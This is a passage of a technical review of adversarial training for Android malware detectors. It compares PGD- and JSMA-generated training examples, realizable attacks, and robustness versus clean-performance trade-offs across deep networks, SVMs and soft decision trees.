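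The individual results favour the second reading. The table gives gains in percentage points on DREBIN20, at the bounds where PK-Greedy or EvadeDroid fooled the detectors most often. (The EvadeDroid results for the tree at ε = 85 come from the version of the study in Bostani's thesis.)

| Features and model | ε | PK-Greedy test: PGD-trained | PK-Greedy test: JSMA-trained | EvadeDroid test: PGD-trained | EvadeDroid test: JSMA-trained |
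|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, deep network | 50 | 32.6 | 59.3 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
| DREBIN, deep network | 80 | 26.4 | 36.3 | 29.6 | 50.9 |
| DREBIN, SVM | 65 | 47.3 | 0.4 | 52.6 | 2.0 |
| DREBIN, SVM | 100 | 46.1 | 0.4 | 49.0 | 0.4 |
| DREBIN, tree | 70 | 32.1 | 46.8 | 15.0 | 17.7 |
| DREBIN, tree | 85 | 19.0 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| RAMDA, deep network | 50 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| RAMDA, deep network | 90 | 45.7 | 47.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
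| RAMDA, SVM | 25 | 74.9 | 35.4 | 71.2 | 73.7 |
| RAMDA, SVM | 65 | 65.4 | 59.4 | 76.7 | 72.5 |
| RAMDA, tree | 30 | 62.1 | 48.9 | 52.9 | 40.5 |
| RAMDA, tree | 75 | 61.1 | 11.3 | 53.3 | 0.7 |

JSMA leads in 11 of these 24 comparisons, again close to half. It leads in all eight for the deep network, but in only two of eight for the tree and one of eight for the SVM.

For the deep network, JSMA is ahead by 10 to 27 points on the DREBIN features but by only 2 to 6 points on the RAMDA features. With 1,000 test apps, the smallest of these leads could be due to chance, though JSMA is ahead in every case.

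The SVM on DREBIN features shows the reverse pattern, with a larger gap. Training with PGD improved its results by 46 to 53 points, while JSMA improved them by two at most. JSMA did help the SVM on RAMDA features. There, PGD was far ahead against PK-Greedy at ε = 25, but the two methods were within six points of each other in the other three comparisons.

The tree's results are the least predictable of the three. On DREBIN features, JSMA training worked better at ε = 70 and PGD training worked better at ε = 85. On RAMDA features, PGD training worked better throughout, and its lead was about 50 points at ε = 75, where JSMA training had almost no effect against EvadeDroid.

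The PGD-trained tree on RAMDA features had a robust accuracy against PK-Greedy of 58.1% at ε = 50, 18.8% at ε = 55 and 49.2% at ε = 60, which suggests caution about any single result for it. The team checked whether the decision boundary had become rougher by measuring how often random points near a training app got a different prediction from the app itself. The roughness scores were 0.16, 0.13 and 0.17, so the boundary was slightly smoother at ε = 55, where the tree was easiest to fool.

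The team does not report a count of wins for APIGraph, but the pattern looks similar. With either feature set, deep networks were often more robust after JSMA training, while the SVM benefited more from PGD training, especially on DREBIN features. APIGraph detectors often had better clean and robust accuracy than those trained on DREBIN20. The team suggests this is because malware and benign apps are easier to tell apart in APIGraph, where they form more distinct groups in two-dimensional plots.

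### The cost in clean performance

The robustness tests used only malware, so they do not penalise false alarms. A detector that called every app malware would have perfect robust accuracy and be useless. The gains therefore need to be read alongside the F1 score on unaltered apps, which combines the share of malware that a detector catches (recall) with the share of its alarms that are correct (precision):

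$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A detector that flagged every app in DREBIN20 as malware would have an F1 score of about 19%. The table shows the F1 scores of actual detectors, including some that Bostani and colleagues trained on working apps from PK-Greedy.

| Features and model | ε | Original | PGD-trained | JSMA-trained | PK-Greedy-trained |
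|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, deep network | 50 | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
| DREBIN, SVM | 100 | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| DREBIN, tree | 70 | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| RAMDA, deep network | 90 | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| RAMDA, SVM | 25 | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |
| RAMDA, tree | 75 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |

The deep network improved more with JSMA than with PGD, and it lost almost no clean performance with either attack.

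Adversarial training with PGD made the SVM more robust but greatly reduced its F1 score. On DREBIN features, the score fell from 86.1% to 72.6% at ε = 100, and the drop grew with ε. On RAMDA features, it fell to 51.8%. If a detector with that score caught 90% of malware, nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Some of the SVM's large gains against the test attacks may therefore come from a greater tendency to classify any app as malware.

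JSMA training usually hurt the SVM and the tree less than PGD training did, but on RAMDA features it still sharply lowered the SVM's F1 score at the smallest bound, ε = 5. The score then stayed roughly level as the bound rose, which the team attributes to the confidence of JSMA's examples staying about the same at larger bounds.

Their explanation for the losses in general resembles the cross-over mixture that motivated friendly adversarial training. PGD and JSMA can turn malware into feature vectors that overlap with those of benign apps but match no working program. A model that learns to classify these vectors as malware then misclassifies some real apps.

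### More adversarial examples per batch

In a second experiment, the team fixed ε at 50 and raised the adversarial fraction from 10% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. At 100%, the attack altered every malicious app in the batch.

A higher fraction generally made all three models more robust, but it again reduced clean performance, mostly for the SVM and the tree. On DREBIN features, the SVM reached a relative gain of more than 60%, and PGD did better than JSMA, but the SVM's clean performance fell markedly as the fraction rose. The deep network often became more robust with little loss of clean performance. On RAMDA features, JSMA tended to make the deep network and the tree more robust than PGD did.

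For the tree, that result differs from the main experiment, where PGD led in all four RAMDA comparisons in the table. The two experiments also used different bounds, and the tree's robustness changes sharply from one bound to the next, so neither experiment shows conclusively which attack suits the tree better.

The deep network performed poorly at some of the larger bounds in the main experiment. Bostani and colleagues suggest that a higher adversarial fraction could correct this. They did not vary the bound and the fraction together, so only the results at ε = 50 support this suggestion.

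### Bounds from 100 to 800

A bound of 100 is small compared with 10,000 features, so PGD might have needed a larger one to find the most damaging examples. The team therefore trained detectors on DREBIN features with PGD bounds from 100 to 800. They kept the test attacks at bounds of 5 to 100, so only the defender's examples became more extreme.

This brought little or no benefit. The SVM did not improve against either attack and sometimes became easier to fool. The deep network improved slightly against EvadeDroid. The tree improved somewhat against PK-Greedy, mainly when the attacker could change few features and the training bound was 600.

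On the worst-case view, a detector that withstands 800 changes should also withstand 50. Evidently, either the search missed the worst case or the model did not learn to resist it. The team ran this test only with PGD, so it doesn't compare PGD with JSMA, but it is evidence against making PGD examples ever more extreme.

### Training on working apps

The team also used PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid as training attacks, but only on DREBIN20 because they are slow. Each of these realistic attacks takes more than 200 seconds to alter an app, while PGD and JSMA take between 0.002 and 0.09 seconds to make an example. The team therefore precomputed how every available change to an app would alter its features, then ran the attacks on the feature vectors. This cut the time to about one second per example, but a single pass through the training data with PK-Greedy could still take 15 hours for the deep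 network.

The table gives the gains in percentage points, at the same bounds as before.

| Features and model | Trained on PK-Greedy, PK-Greedy test | Trained on PK-Greedy, EvadeDroid test | Trained on EvadeDroid, PK-Greedy test | Trained on EvadeDroid, EvadeDroid test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, deep network | 63.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| DREBIN, SVM | 9.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| DREBIN, tree | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
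| RAMDA, deep network | 63.2 | 31.0 | 86.0 | 84.8 |
| RAMDA, SVM | 35.1 | 19.6 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| RAMDA, tree | 60.1 | 21.3 | 62.2 | 41.7 |

On DREBIN features, the deep network trained on PK-Greedy gained 63.6 points against PK-Greedy but only 0.3 against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA at the same bound gained 59.3 and 48.4 points, respectively, even though JSMA has no rule to ensure that its examples correspond to working apps. In this case, insisting on realizable examples would have taken more effort and given the network almost no added protection against EvadeDroid.

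RAMDA features gave the opposite result. The deep network trained on EvadeDroid gained about 85 points against both attacks, the best result in either table of gains, and its F1 score fell by only half a point. The team suggests that, with so few features, searching without the gradient, as EvadeDroid does, may uncover more kinds of weakness than following it, which can lead to the same weak points repeatedly. McFadden and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the advantage of training on REPLICANT's more varied examples.

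The team counted how often each feature changed during training and during the test attacks. For the deep network trained on EvadeDroid, the features that changed most in training overlapped with those that both test attacks changed most. The overlap was similar for the network trained on JSMA. The team concluded that hardening works when the defender's examples alter the features that attackers will alter. The plots cover only detectors that had become fairly robust, so they don't show whether the overlap is smaller when training fails.

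Training on realizable examples reduced clean performance much less. On RAMDA features, the SVM trained on EvadeDroid had an F1 score of 71.2%, close to the original's 71.3%, while training with PGD and JSMA at the same bound lowered the score to 51.0% and 53.1%, respectively. Training on EvadeDroid also improved robustness much less, by 23 to 32 points compared with 59 to 77 for PGD and JSMA.

### A conditional answer

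Bostani and colleagues conclude that no single choice of training examples is best. The outcome depends on the model, the features, the perturbation bound, the fraction of training examples that are adversarial, and whether those examples are realizable. They also find that highly confident examples are "not always necessary" and that low-confidence ones sometimes give better robustness.

They direct this conclusion at Li and colleagues, whose PAD defence relies on a search that approximates the worst-case attack. The results challenge the general premise that such a search yields a detector able to resist weaker attacks, but they do not test PAD itself, which adds a second network and combines several forms of PGD.

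The study's DREBIN results also show that realistic examples do not always give better protection, contrary to earlier findings. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that they did for Windows malware, and an extended version of *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, by several members of the same team, reached a similar conclusion. The extended version and the 2023 study by Lucas and colleagues both reported that unrealistic examples harm clean performance. Here they harmed it for the SVM but barely affected the deep network. Dyrmishi and colleagues also saw no benefit from using more unrealistic examples, whereas a higher adversarial fraction helped most of the Android detectors.

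Bostani and colleagues recommend deep networks over linear models and, where possible, dense features with few dimensions. They recommend realizable examples for a deep network on such features, and unrealistic examples only for a deep network or a tree on sparse features.

They suggest avoiding adversarial training for linear models unless the defender uses small bounds or low-confidence examples. This advice is harder to reconcile with the results. On DREBIN features, JSMA preserved more of the SVM's clean performance but added almost no robustness at the bounds in the table. On RAMDA features, it added considerable robustness but left the F1 score below 55%.

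## Why the result depends on the type of model

In the Android experiments, deep networks usually gained more robustness from JSMA examples and linear SVMs from PGD examples. For soft decision trees, the better choice depended on the perturbation bound. Bostani and colleagues attribute much of this to flexibility, meaning how freely a model can shape its decision boundary. The linear SVM is the least flexible of the three, and it is simple enough that we can work out a training step by hand.

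### One training step on a linear detector

A linear detector has a fixed weight for each feature. It sums the weights of the features an app has, adds a constant (the bias), and flags the app as malware if the total is positive. This total is the score margin $m$ with its sign reversed.

Suppose a detector gives a malicious app's three features weights of 2, 1.5 and 1. With a bias of −1.2, the app's score is 3.3. The attacker can add six features that are common in benign apps, with weights of −2, −1.5, −1, −1, −0.5 and −0.5. Adding the first two lowers the score to −0.2, which barely evades detection, and JSMA would stop there. Adding all six, as PGD might if the bound allows it, lowers the score to −3.2.

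SVMs normally train on the hinge loss, which for malware with score $s$ is $\max(0,\,1-s)$. The loss is 1.2 for the version with two added features and 4.2 for the version with six. But the slope of the loss is the same for both, because it is −1 wherever the score is below 1. A training step of size 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 to the bias and to the weight of every feature in the training example, whichever version that is. (This leaves out the SVM's usual penalty on large weights.) If the detector trains on $x'$, the score of any other app $z$ rises by

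$$\Delta s(z) = 0.5\,\left(1 + \text{number of features that } x' \text{ and } z \text{ share}\right)$$

The table shows the result of one step from the original weights on each version. The harmless app has the feature with weight 2 and the last four of the six benign features.

| | Malware with two added features | Malware with six added features | Harmless app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | −0.2 | −3.2 | −2.2 |
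| After a step on the two-feature version | 2.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| After a step on the six-feature version | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

After a training step on the two-feature version, the six-feature version still evades detection. A step on the six-feature version lets the detector catch both, but the detector then also flags the harmless app. The last four benign features had kept that app's score low, and the step made their weights less negative.

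The difference comes from which features the attack changed, not from the higher loss, since both steps move each weight by the same amount. Suppose the attacker instead adds the features with weights −1.5, −1 and −1. The score is again −0.2, so this example has the same confidence as the two-feature version. But a training step on this example raises the score of the six-feature version to 0.3, so the detector catches it, and leaves the harmless app at −0.2, just short of a false alarm.

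Low-confidence examples can also involve more features as training continues. After the step on the two-feature version, the undisguised malware scores 5.3, and JSMA now has to add all six features to lower its score to −0.2. A step on this new example moves the harmless app from −1.2 to 1.8, so the false alarm occurs one round later.

Bostani and colleagues suggest that high-confidence examples help the SVM because they can shift a linear boundary a long way and expose larger vulnerable regions, while reducing performance on clean inputs. They did not test this explanation. In the arithmetic, PGD shifts the boundary further because it changes more features, which is one way this could happen.

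### Forgetting earlier corrections

Suppose the detector has just trained on the six-feature version and next trains on the harmless app it now flags. This step subtracts 0.5 from the bias and from the weights of the app's five features. The harmless app's score returns to −2.2, but the disguised malware shares all five features, so its score falls from 1.8 to −1.2 and it evades detection again.

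Bostani and colleagues illustrate this kind of forgetting with a diagram in which a straight boundary moves to catch new adversarial examples and lets earlier ones through, while a curved boundary catches both. The diagram only illustrates an intuition, and they did not measure how often their SVMs forgot earlier examples. It would be fairly simple to test this by saving adversarial examples from different stages of training and checking how many the final detector still catches.

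Forgetting can be temporary. If the invented detector repeats the same two steps, the disguised malware ends at 0.8 and the harmless app at −2.2, both correct. The problem lasts when no set of weights can classify every example correctly. For example, malware might have neither of two features, an attacker might be able to add both, and two harmless apps might have one each. In a linear model, the scores of the original and altered malware add up to the same total as the scores of the two harmless apps. Classifying all four correctly would require the first total to be positive and the second negative, so the detector must get at least one wrong, and more training can only change which one.

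### Local corrections in a deep network

A network with a hidden layer can avoid this. Suppose the invented detector gains a hidden unit that outputs 1 when an app has all three malicious features and 0 otherwise. Giving this unit a weight of 4 raises the score of the six-feature version from −3.2 to 0.8. The harmless app has only one of the three features, so its score stays at −2.2. The boundary moves only for apps with all three malicious features.

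Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a linear model cannot both keep its output constant around each training input and give different outputs to different inputs. They add that a network with enough hidden units can do both, though training may not find such a solution. Capacity also matters, as Mądry and colleagues showed with the smallest networks in their MNIST experiments.

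Some evidence from images suggests that adversarial training changes where a deep network's decision boundary lies. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to estimate the distance from images to the boundary after each pass through the training data. During ordinary training, the boundary moved closer to the images even while the test error was falling. Adversarial training largely prevented this. The networks had the same design in both cases, so a lack of capacity does not easily explain why the boundary moved closer in ordinary training. The study did not include linear models or compare high-confidence with low-confidence examples.

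Bostani and colleagues found that the type of model clearly matters for malware. The deep network usually kept its F1 score, while the SVM lost much of its own. Local corrections would produce this pattern, but the team did not look at the hidden units or vary the size of the network, so this explanation is still a conjecture. It is also incomplete, because a network that can make local corrections should be able to learn from PGD examples too, and this ability alone does not explain why JSMA examples helped it more.

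### Adversarial training as a penalty on the weights

For a linear model, the attacker's best alteration follows directly from the weights, and the inner maximisation needs no search. Goodfellow and colleagues worked this out for logistic regression, a linear model trained on cross-entropy. If the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the worst-case loss on an input $x$ with label $y$ (1 or −1) is

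$$\ln\left(1+\exp\left(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y\,(w\cdot x+b)\right)\right)$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is the bias and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Adversarial training is therefore ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. With other limits on the attacker, as *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows, the penalty falls on a different measure of the weights, their dual norm.

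Most penalties of this kind are added to the loss, but this one is applied inside the loss function, so it fades for inputs that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin. If the model already fits the data poorly, the penalty does not fade, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that adversarial training then makes the fit worse. The SVM on RAMDA features may be such a case, since its F1 score was only 71.3% before adversarial training.

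The penalty grows with the perturbation bound. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes this geometrically: a moderate attack moves some of the training data across the boundary, and a strong one moves all of it. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove what happens at the extreme for models that predict a number instead of a class. The training objective becomes

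$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(|y_i - x_i\cdot\beta| + \delta\lVert\beta\rVert_*\right)^2$$

where β is the list of weights, δ is the perturbation bound and $\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ is the dual norm. Once δ reaches $\lVert X^\top y\rVert/\lVert y\rVert_1$, where $X$ is the table of inputs and $y$ the list of target values, setting every weight to zero minimises this objective. The model then gives the same output for every input, which makes it impossible to fool and also useless.

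This threshold does not apply to the Android SVM, which is a classifier trained on a mixture of altered and unaltered apps. But the SVM's F1 score on DREBIN features also fell further with larger PGD bounds. JSMA examples should add a smaller penalty at large bounds, because JSMA often leaves much of the bound unused.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) reports the trade-off for a linear classifier on a two-class version of MNIST. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked test images from 14.95% to 74.65% and lowered it on unaltered ones from 92.10% to 70.05%. The sum of the absolute values of the classifier's weights fell from 41.08 to 13.69.

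### Spreading the weights

Binary features call for a different penalty, because the attacker is limited in the number of changes. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, studied a linear SVM on Drebin features. If an attacker changes $K$ features of an app $x$ to get $x'$, then

$$\frac{s(x)-s(x')}{K} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}| \;\le\; \max_j |w_j|$$

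where $|w_{(1)}|$ is the largest absolute weight, $|w_{(2)}|$ the next largest, and so on. The average damage per change can't exceed the largest weight, so a defender can limit the damage by keeping that weight small.

In the invented detector, the six benign features have a total weight of −6.5. If the detector spread this evenly, each would weigh about −1.08, and an attacker would need four changes to evade detection instead of two. Adding all six would still lower the score to −3.2, so spreading the weights helps against an attacker limited to a few changes but not against one who can add every feature.

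An ordinary SVM already has a penalty on its weights. According to Demontis and colleagues, earlier work had shown that this penalty is equivalent to training against small changes spread over all features. An attacker who completely changes a few features calls for a penalty on the largest weight instead. They therefore set upper and lower limits on every weight rather than training on adversarial examples, and used simulated attacks only to choose the limits.

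With each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of benign apps, an attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features. The same reduction took fifteen changes against the SVM with limited weights, which detected unaltered malware only slightly less often. Neither detector can withstand an attacker who changes enough features to make malware look almost identical to benign apps, because the features then no longer distinguish the two.

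### When adversarial training makes a linear model easier to fool

With too little data, training against the worst case can lower robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove this for a simple two-class problem. One informative feature equals $r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the rest are random noise. The attacker shifts the informative feature towards the other class, but never far enough to change the input's true class.

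If there are fewer training samples than noise features, a linear classifier can separate the training data using noise alone. Adversarial training shifts every sample towards the boundary, which makes the informative feature look weaker, so the classifier gives more of its weight to the noise. The share of test inputs that it gets wrong under attack is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}{\varphi}\right)$$

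where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the training bound, and φ depends on the noise, the test bound and the ratio of features to samples. The error rises steadily with the training bound.

With 1,000 features, 50 samples, a noise variance of 1, $r = 12$ and a test bound of 4.5, φ is typically about 3. The formula gives an error of about 2% with ordinary training and about 31% with adversarial training at the test bound.

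The result also holds when the attacker can change any feature but the total change is limited. This kind of limit is the closest match to counting changes in binary features. Clarysse and colleagues conclude that weaker training attacks work better in this setting, contrary to the usual advice. In experiments with small sets of bird photographs, training against adversarial lighting made neural networks less robust with fewer than about 200 images and more robust with more.

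The worst-case example is clearly the wrong one to train on here, but this probably does not explain the Android results. Bostani's team trained on about 91,000 apps from DREBIN20 with 10,000 or 379 features, so they had far more samples than features. PGD training also made their SVM more robust, as expected with enough data.

Results for linear models on artificial data can also mislead. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a simple problem in which a classifier keeps perfect clean accuracy even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, but this does not happen on CIFAR-10.

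### The soft tree's erratic results

The soft decision tree falls between the other two models in flexibility, but its results were the least stable. Its design comes from *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017). Each split computes a weighted sum of all the features and turns it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf, the end point of a path through the tree, holds a fixed probability for each class. A tree with five levels of splits has 32 leaves.

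Frosst and Hinton normally take the tree's prediction from the leaf that an input is most likely to reach. A small change in a split near the top can send many inputs to a different leaf, possibly with a different label. That could make the tree's robustness sensitive to small differences in training.

They also report two difficulties in training such trees. First, a split can get stuck when it sends nearly all the data down one branch, because its gradient is then close to zero. To counter this, they added a penalty that favours even splits. Second, the lower a split is in the tree, the less data it receives. If the roughly 9,500 malicious training apps in DREBIN20 were spread evenly over 32 leaves, each leaf would receive only about 300.

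Either difficulty might explain why the Android tree did well at one bound and badly at the next, but this is a conjecture based on the tree's design. Bostani and colleagues did not examine individual splits or leaves.

The swing could also be due to chance. In preliminary tests, the team found that the same model's F1 score could vary between runs with identical settings, so they fixed the random seeds. That makes each result reproducible, but it doesn't show whether another seed would have given a very different one. Training the tree several times at each bound would show how much of the swing comes from the bound.

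### The boundary-roughness test

Bostani and colleagues tested only one explanation, that a rougher decision boundary makes a model easier to fool. They measured roughness as the share of an app's random neighbours that the model puts in a different class from the app itself. The measure comes from *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* by Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2020), who found on CIFAR-10 that networks with high values were also more vulnerable to PGD.

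The Android test used models trained with PGD on RAMDA features. The table gives each model's roughness and its robust accuracy against PK-Greedy.

| Model | Roughness at ε = 50, 55 and 60 | Robust accuracy at ε = 50, 55 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.82, 0.82, 0.84 | 55.7%, 58.6%, 57.8% |
| SVM | 0.26, 0.31, 0.26 | 74.6%, 76.0%, 77.6% |
| Soft tree | 0.16, 0.13, 0.17 | 58.1%, 18.8%, 49.2% |

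The tree's boundary was slightly smoother at ε = 55 than at ε = 50, so roughness does not explain the 39-point fall in its robust accuracy. The SVM had a smoother boundary than the deep network and was more robust, but the tree had the smoothest boundary of all and was the easiest to fool at two of the three bounds. The team concludes that a smooth boundary is not enough to make a malware detector robust.

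That conclusion is reasonable, but the measure has its own limits. Random changes are a poor substitute for an attack because most do not push the score consistently in one direction. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on random noise still misclassified 86.2% of images altered by FGSM, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on FGSM examples.

The measure also counts changes from benign to malware the same as changes from malware to benign, although only the latter help an attacker. About nine in ten apps in the training data are benign. If the test sampled apps in that proportion, a detector that labelled every random neighbour as malware would have a roughness of about 0.9, and one that labelled every neighbour as benign would have a roughness of about 0.1. The network's 0.82 and the tree's 0.13 are close to these values. The scores may therefore reflect how each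 model labels unfamiliar inputs more than the shape of its boundary. Measuring roughness separately for malware and benign apps would settle this.

### Hardening boosted trees

Ordinary trees, which have abrupt splits, can also learn from adversarial examples if the attack does not need gradients. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) tested boosted trees on telling handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Before adversarial training, boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to fool of seven models, although they were among the most accurate on unaltered digits.

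The team's method, adversarial boosting, attacks the current model before building each new tree. For each of the 11,876 training images, it searches for the change of at most 28 pixels that most reduces the margin for the correct class. The resulting examples are high-confidence because the search continues after the first misclassification. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million of them.

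To get an acceptable error rate, the team had to raise the maximum depth of the trees from 4 to 6. The hardened model's test error was then 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original. It was the most robust model in the comparison as measured by the number of pixels an attacker had to change. But it was easier to fool than the original as measured by the total size of the changes, their Euclidean distance or the largest change to any pixel.

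This side effect matters less for malware detectors with binary features, where a feature either changes completely or not at all. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the total change and the Euclidean distance then depend only on how many features change, and that the largest change to a single feature gives the attacker no useful information.

The result shows that high-confidence examples can work well for trees, at least with enough depth. The team did not train on low-confidence examples, so the result does not show that high-confidence ones work better. Boosting also differs from training a single soft tree. Each round of boosting adds a tree and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, while a soft tree adjusts all its splits at every step, so a new correction can overwrite an old one. Bostani and colleagues limited their soft tree to five levels, and their results do not show whether a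 larger one would have been more stable.

### Recommendations by model type

The table lists Bostani and colleagues' advice for each type of model, including how much of the malware to alter in training.

| Model | Training examples | Adversarial fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Small bounds or low-confidence examples; no unrealizable examples | Small, and never all the malware |
| Soft tree | Unrealizable examples only with sparse features | Small |
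| Deep network | Realizable examples with dense features; unrealizable ones only with sparse features | Can be higher, even with larger bounds |

For any model, they suggest starting with a small adversarial fraction and raising it gradually while checking both clean performance and robustness.

The advice for linear models is hard to follow as it stands. It allows low-confidence examples but rules out unrealizable ones, and the study generated its low-confidence examples with JSMA, which does not ensure that they are realizable. The advice for trees has weak support because the gains on sparse features varied from 1.8 to 46.8 points in the comparisons at the most damaging bounds.

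A defender who needs a linear model can limit its weights directly, as Demontis and colleagues did, instead of using adversarial training, which acts on such a model largely through its weights. The detector then does not train on adversarial examples, so the defender does not have to decide how confident they should be, but may still need simulated attacks to choose the limits. Bostani and colleagues did not include such a detector in their comparison, so it is unclear how it would perform against PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid.

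## Whether confidence explains the difference between PGD and JSMA

In Bostani and colleagues' framework, a defender varies the confidence of training examples by switching between PGD and JSMA. But the two attacks also differ in other ways, any of which could explain why one produces a more robust detector than the other.

### Other differences between the attacks

JSMA usually changes fewer features than PGD because it stops earlier. Training on two examples with the same score can lead to quite different corrections, as in the invented linear detector. The number and choice of changed features can therefore affect robustness even if confidence stays the same.

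PGD and JSMA may also have differed in which changes they could make. Bostani and colleagues adapted PGD from Li and colleagues, who let the attacker add and remove features. The JSMA formula of Papernot and colleagues scores only increases in feature values, which for binary features means additions. If Bostani and colleagues kept both conventions, PGD could produce feature vectors that JSMA could not.

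PGD has to round its result, but JSMA doesn't because it changes whole features from the start. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* shows that rounding can make examples near the decision boundary fail. When the study used Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distance attack on an undefended Android detector, at most 49.45% of the attacks succeeded after ordinary rounding. PGD examples survived rounding better because they lay further past the boundary. High confidence may therefore help PGD training indirectly, because more of the examples still fool the model after rounding.

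The same study proposes a rounding rule that raised the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack to 100%. The rule starts from the unaltered app, makes whole changes in order of size, and stops as soon as the detector labels the app benign. It would usually turn a high-confidence PGD example into a low-confidence one, because it drops every change after the first misclassification. So the rounding rule can determine an example's confidence, regardless of the loss the search reached.

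An attack's reliability matters too. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined several defences that combined adversarial training with another method. Many were less robust than adversarial training alone. Their explanation is that a model will not resist stronger attacks if its training attack often fails to find adversarial examples. By this account, a defender needs an attack that finds an adversarial example wherever one exists, which is a separate requirement from high confidence. PGD and JSMA could differ in how often they succeed during training, and the difference could vary between an SVM, a tree and a deep network.

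### The confidence gap during training

Bostani and colleagues showed the confidence gap on ten malware samples and one deep network without adversarial training. They report the same pattern in other subsets of samples, but this is little evidence of whether the gap appears in SVMs, trees or a network halfway through adversarial training.

The stopping rules make some gap likely in any model. But the gap can disappear when JSMA cannot fool the model within the bound, because JSMA then also makes every change it is allowed.

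An attack like JSMA should stop early less often as training succeeds. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* introduces σ-binary, an attack that looks for the fewest binary changes that fool a detector. Its successful attacks needed a median of 4 changes against an undefended network and 30 against a network trained on a mixture of attacks. With a limit of 50 changes, σ-binary fooled the undefended network every time but the hardened one only 65.17% of the time. On the remaining third of the malware, an attack like JSMA would rarely stop early. The confidence gap between PGD and JSMA is therefore probably larger on an undefended network than late in successful training.

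PGD's search can also get worse as the model changes. The table shows how often different attacks succeeded in the same study, with no limit on the number of changes.

| Test attack | No defence | Trained on rounded multi-step FGSM | Trained on a mixture of attacks | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature PGD | 100% | 79.96% | 32.76% | 69.14% |
| Proportional PGD | 100% | 89.21% | 91.75% | 79.90% |
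| Equal-change PGD | 100% | 85.47% | 84.09% | 75.52% |
| Mimicry | 99.81% | 83.92% | 83.09% | 67.20% |
| σ-binary | 100% | 99.45% | 96.62% | 94.56% |

All three forms of PGD appear equally effective against the undefended network. But against the network trained on a mixture of attacks, single-feature PGD succeeded about a third of the time, while the other two succeeded more than 80% of the time. A comparison of PGD and JSMA on an undefended model could be just as misleading about what happens later in training.

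The soft decision tree also limits the loss, because each leaf's class probabilities are the same for every input. If the lowest probability any leaf gives malware is 0.05, no alteration to a malware sample can raise its loss above 3.0. This restricts how much the losses from PGD and JSMA can differ, and the limit changes as training updates the leaves.

For the SVM, the confidence gap probably exists but may not matter in itself, because the hinge loss has the same slope for an example that barely evades the classifier as for one that evades it by a wide margin.

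It would be easy to check this by recording the loss, number of changes and success of every training example for both attacks. These records would show whether PGD's examples had higher confidence in the cases where PGD training did better or worse.

### Two counts and two formulas

The December 2024 version of the study reported that JSMA training gave more robustness than PGD training in 137 of 240 cases. The November 2025 revision reports 120.

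Between the two versions, Bostani and colleagues changed the way they calculated the gain from adversarial training:

$$\text{2024: } R_{\text{AT}} = R_h - (R_v - R_u) \qquad\qquad \text{2025: } R_{\text{AT}} = R_h - R_v$$

Here $R_h$ and $R_v$ are again the robust accuracies of the hardened and original detectors, and $R_u$ is the original detector's robust accuracy against an unbounded attack.

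The 2024 formula removed only the robustness that came from limiting the attacker. It still counted any robustness the original detector had against an unlimited attack as a gain from adversarial training. For the SVM on RAMDA features, $R_u$ was 10.0% against PK-Greedy, so a hardened SVM that was no better than the original would have shown a gain of 10 points under the 2024 formula, while the 2025 formula correctly gives zero.

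However, the new formula cannot explain the lower count. In each comparison, the PGD-trained and JSMA-trained detectors come from the same original detector and are tested against the same attack, so $R_v$ and $R_u$ are the same for both. Either formula therefore adjusts both scores by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

The deep network on RAMDA features at ε = 50 is an example. Against PK-Greedy, PGD training gained 55.7 points in the first version and 47.4 in the second, while JSMA training gained 59.6 and 51.2. Both gains fell by about 8.3 points, which is the value of $R_u$ for that network, so the gain from JSMA training remained almost four points larger.

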